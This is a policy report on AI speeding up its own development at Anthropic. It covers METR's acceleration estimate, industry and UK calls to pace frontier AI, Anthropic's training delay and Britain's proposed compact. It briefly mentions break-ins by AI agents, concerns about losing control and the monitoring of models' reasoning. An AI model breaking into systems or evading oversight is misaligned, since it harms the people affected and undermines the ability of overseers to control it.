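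METR's figure is the most useful because it measures results. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders who followed only public models would have missed part of the acceleration. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

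METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it is less sure about other explanations. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Causes other than AI also probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

Anthropic and METR both have interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors, although it also strengthens the case for regulating the company. METR is a nonprofit, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. METR also needs Anthropic's consent to investigate further.

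METR has criticised Anthropic before, though. In May, a METR review (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and METR thought it had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automated all of it. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either, so they were not just confirming what they already believed.

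METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If METR is right about the acceleration, that is a serious reason to withhold them. But the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement where the evidence matters most.

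### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace once, through better tools, without starting a runaway process. Suppose that each step of progress makes AI enough better at research to add a further k steps. One step then leads in the end to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

steps, provided that k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the total is two steps, and if k is 0.9, it is ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a much fuller model of the same problem in a July note for METR.

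We would expect the pace to double if k were about 0.5, but it would also reach double on its way higher if k were above 1. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out whether the pace is still rising. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make four years' worth of progress, by the old standard, in the next two years. If its pace keeps doubling every year from there, it will make nearly nine.

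Several observations suggest that no self-sustaining loop exists yet. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, but the company had recorded no fully automated process for developing new models, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised AISI's findings. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, although its agents did far more work than a year earlier.

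METR, by contrast, found no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view of these possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion.

Forecasts that extend the trend in Claude's share of research are uncertain because two data points fit many curves. The share rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. If it rises by the same amount in the next six months, it will reach about 51% by February 2027, but if the odds multiply by the same factor as before, it will reach about 92%. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027. That is possible, but where such a curve will flatten is hard to predict from its early part,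 and the last tasks that people lead are probably the hardest to automate.

Customers may also see little of the acceleration. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a developer who used Anthropic's models throughout the period, reports that several newer versions followed instructions worse than older ones. This is compatible with METR's result, because a model can improve quickly on well-specified tests and still disappoint someone with a messy project.

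### Calls for a common brake

Employees of AI companies made one of the calls for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked governments to support international work on the tools and rules that countries would need if they ever chose to slow automated AI development. Governments could prepare these tools without ever using them. The AI Futures Project defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a specified level, and it suggests that governments may do well to start with domestic rules.

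On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. The break-ins by AI agents had also happened that summer, and he listed loss of control among the risks that worried him, with a link to Anthropic's own account of its incidents. His June essay, written before anyone knew of those break-ins, had asked governments for mandatory testing but had not asked companies to slow down. The September essay therefore can't show whether the rapid progress alone would have changed his mind.

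Amodei proposed coordination within the industry and between countries. He also committed Anthropic to one measure it could take alone, which was to give outside evaluators a place inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI promised to do the same. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not fully kept their promise, because they also wanted to protect their trade secrets. The shortfall matters for every later pledge, because an evaluator with an employee's access is one of the few people outside management who could see whether a company had really slowed down.

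Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, arguing that a careful company that stops alone only hands the lead to others. Pachocki's proposal of 22 November addresses this difficulty. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Sam Altman endorsed the idea. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), one possible milestone is finding an alternative to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

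The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If L is the model's average prediction error, or loss, in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He says he doesn't know which ones, and he is not proposing that range as the limit.

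A perplexity limit would stay useful longer than a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the model falls under a compute threshold but still has the same perplexity. But training after the prediction stage can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity its developer measured earlier. Companies also use different data, so they would need a common sample that no model had seen in training. Pachocki accepts that developers would have to combine several measures.

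He did not name a first limit or a date, so his proposal does not yet constrain anyone, including OpenAI. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that they also set no threshold or timeline and named no one to enforce the promise.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a measure that does constrain his company. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend.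 Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build models to alignment and security work, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because the first group moved indefinitely. Scripps News adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had still released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the pause covers only some newer models.

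Before October 2025, Anthropic needed 12 weeks to make about as much progress as it makes in six at its recent pace. But it does not lose all of that progress during the six-week delay, since researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing the next run. Six weeks is most of a two-month lead, and Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

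Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Research on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before any leading developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finished a new model every six weeks, as Anthropic roughly did between July and October, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest model for a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, and with a 90-day wait, usually two. A legal wait that long would slow any loop considerably, while the 14-day wait is closer to a trial run. Much would also depend on what counts as "significantly more powerful", because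 a developer could advance in small steps that never trigger the wait.

Outsiders can't verify either of Anthropic's measures. Nobody else saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody will see the day pretraining begins. The company will also decide which research counts as safety work. The distinction is often unclear, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge such cases, but he didn't say one would.

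### Looking for an incident behind the delay

Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is true, the delay is one of the clearest cases so far of a developer restraining itself because of a trend.

Rumours circulated in the industry that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, the company confirmed on 1 December that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but said that this had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

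The dates make it unlikely that this discovery caused the delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Anthropic therefore made the decision at least five weeks before the essay. The prospectus also predates METR's report of 5 November and the protest on 19 November, when more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. These events may have influenced how Amodei announced the delay, but Anthropic had already decided on it.

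The summer's break-ins are harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. By October, Anthropic had spent months repairing the security and alignment faults they exposed, and it wants the extra weeks for work on security and alignment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists recent events alongside the announcement, and five of them are break-ins or attempted break-ins by AI agents, including Anthropic's own. Amodei's statement may be accurate in the narrow sense that no new incident triggered the decision, but Anthropic might not have made the same decision without the summer's break-ins.

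Anthropic's earlier policy is some evidence that the forecast was a cause of the delay. The company had planned to make its models harder to steal by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. METR's estimate put Anthropic at or near that point, and Anthropic could see the same internal data before METR published. A company that took its own threshold seriously would be working on stronger protection for its weights. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood, which should make the forecast's role easier to judge.

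Sceptics suspect a commercial motive for the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later the company presented the delay as a safety measure, although it had first disclosed it as a business risk. Scientific American noted the same pattern in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown shortly after filing confidentially for the listing. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". At that time, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did too, a condition that might never have been met. The November delay does not depend on what rivals do.

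Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their $83 offering price the week before the essay (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). On the day Amodei published it, they rose 15.9% to $106.45 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, the likely loss of revenue made the decision more convincing. This time, investors evidently did not expect a great loss. But the rise is poor evidence of the company's motive, because the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay.

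The timing of the delay suited Anthropic's interests, but the delay itself is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company gave up some time and reassigned well over 100 people, although no new incident forced it to. The sacrifice was smaller than the headlines implied, and the summer's events probably made the decision easier.

### The law Amodei wants

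Amodei's proposed wait is one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments that also cover models companies use only internally, mandatory testing by a government agency or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and capability thresholds that a developer could not cross without corresponding improvements in safety. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

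Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's lobbyists had been seeking weaker rules. Politico reported on 16 October that the company was promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic official soon said that the company would revise that provision. The stricter November principles do not yet have bill text or a sponsor.

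The details will determine how much the principles achieve. thezvi, who supports most of them, doubts that lawmakers can write risk-report requirements that an unwilling company couldn't evade, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another as its real policy. Other critics reject the approach altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

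### The letter to the prime minister

The directors of the British government's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the prime minister on 29 November and published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. They drew on three years of the Institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. They believed that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that AI could speed up its own development considerably in 2027.

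Their argument holds even if automation is only partial. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check the work. Mistakes those systems miss can then affect the next models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments learn late what the models can do. De Zoete and Burnikell saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

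They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". Inc. Russia reports that they listed possible obstacles to progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

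Burnham therefore could not treat AISI, METR and Anthropic as three independent sources, because all three relied largely on measurements from inside Anthropic. AISI also has its own experience of testing models, but it depends on the companies for access. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

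On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He repeated the directors' central conclusion and their admission of uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

According to ITPro, he proposed four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" based on these principles at their summit in November 2027.

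### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Burnham disclosed in the same session that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's state pensions and benefits. The attack had forced the government to take some services offline the week before. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. WSOC-TV reports that the authorities had not yet established who was responsible.

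He gave MPs a forecast and an incident on the same day, and the two need different remedies. After an attack on a ministry, a government needs better defended systems and faster reporting. Britain had two such measures coming, a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a National Cyber Action Plan due the following week. The bill would make operators of services such as energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. Officials can hardly have written a national plan in the few days since the attack, so the attack can at most have made the plan more urgent.

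Most of Burnham's principles fit the forecast better than the attack. An attacker who uses an AI tool is in control of it, so a rule that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong would not have protected the department. Only the part about bad actors clearly applies to the attack. The compact is mainly a response to the fear that developers will lose control of their own systems, a fear that the summer's break-ins had already made more credible.

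But AISI's letter can't have produced the compact by itself either, because its directors signed it only a day before the hearing. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. In September, after the break-ins and before the attack on the department, he had said that giving his AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table had raised the level of discussion in government. Most likely, Burnham had decided months earlier to make AI a priority, and the letter gave him an official argument for it. The attack gave MPs and the press an immediate reason to pay attention.

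### What Britain has committed

So far the British response consists mostly of promises. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research and managing risks. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The standards could become the basis for a law, but reports of his appearance mention no new money for AISI and no bill that would restrict developers. The cyber bill applies to operators of essential services, not to the companies that build AI models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, is quoted by ITPro as wanting Britain to make transparency a condition of operating in the country, which would give the second principle some legal force.

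Britain has an institution, AISI, that can follow the trend. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. President Trump has rejected outside guardrails. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that U.S. legislation has largely stalled, though that may change under the new Congress.

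The compact is almost a year away, and at the recent pace the time horizon of AI systems would grow about eightfold by then. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the summit to act, but the only earlier step he can take without other governments is to make the voluntary standards compulsory in Britain, which he has not said he will do.
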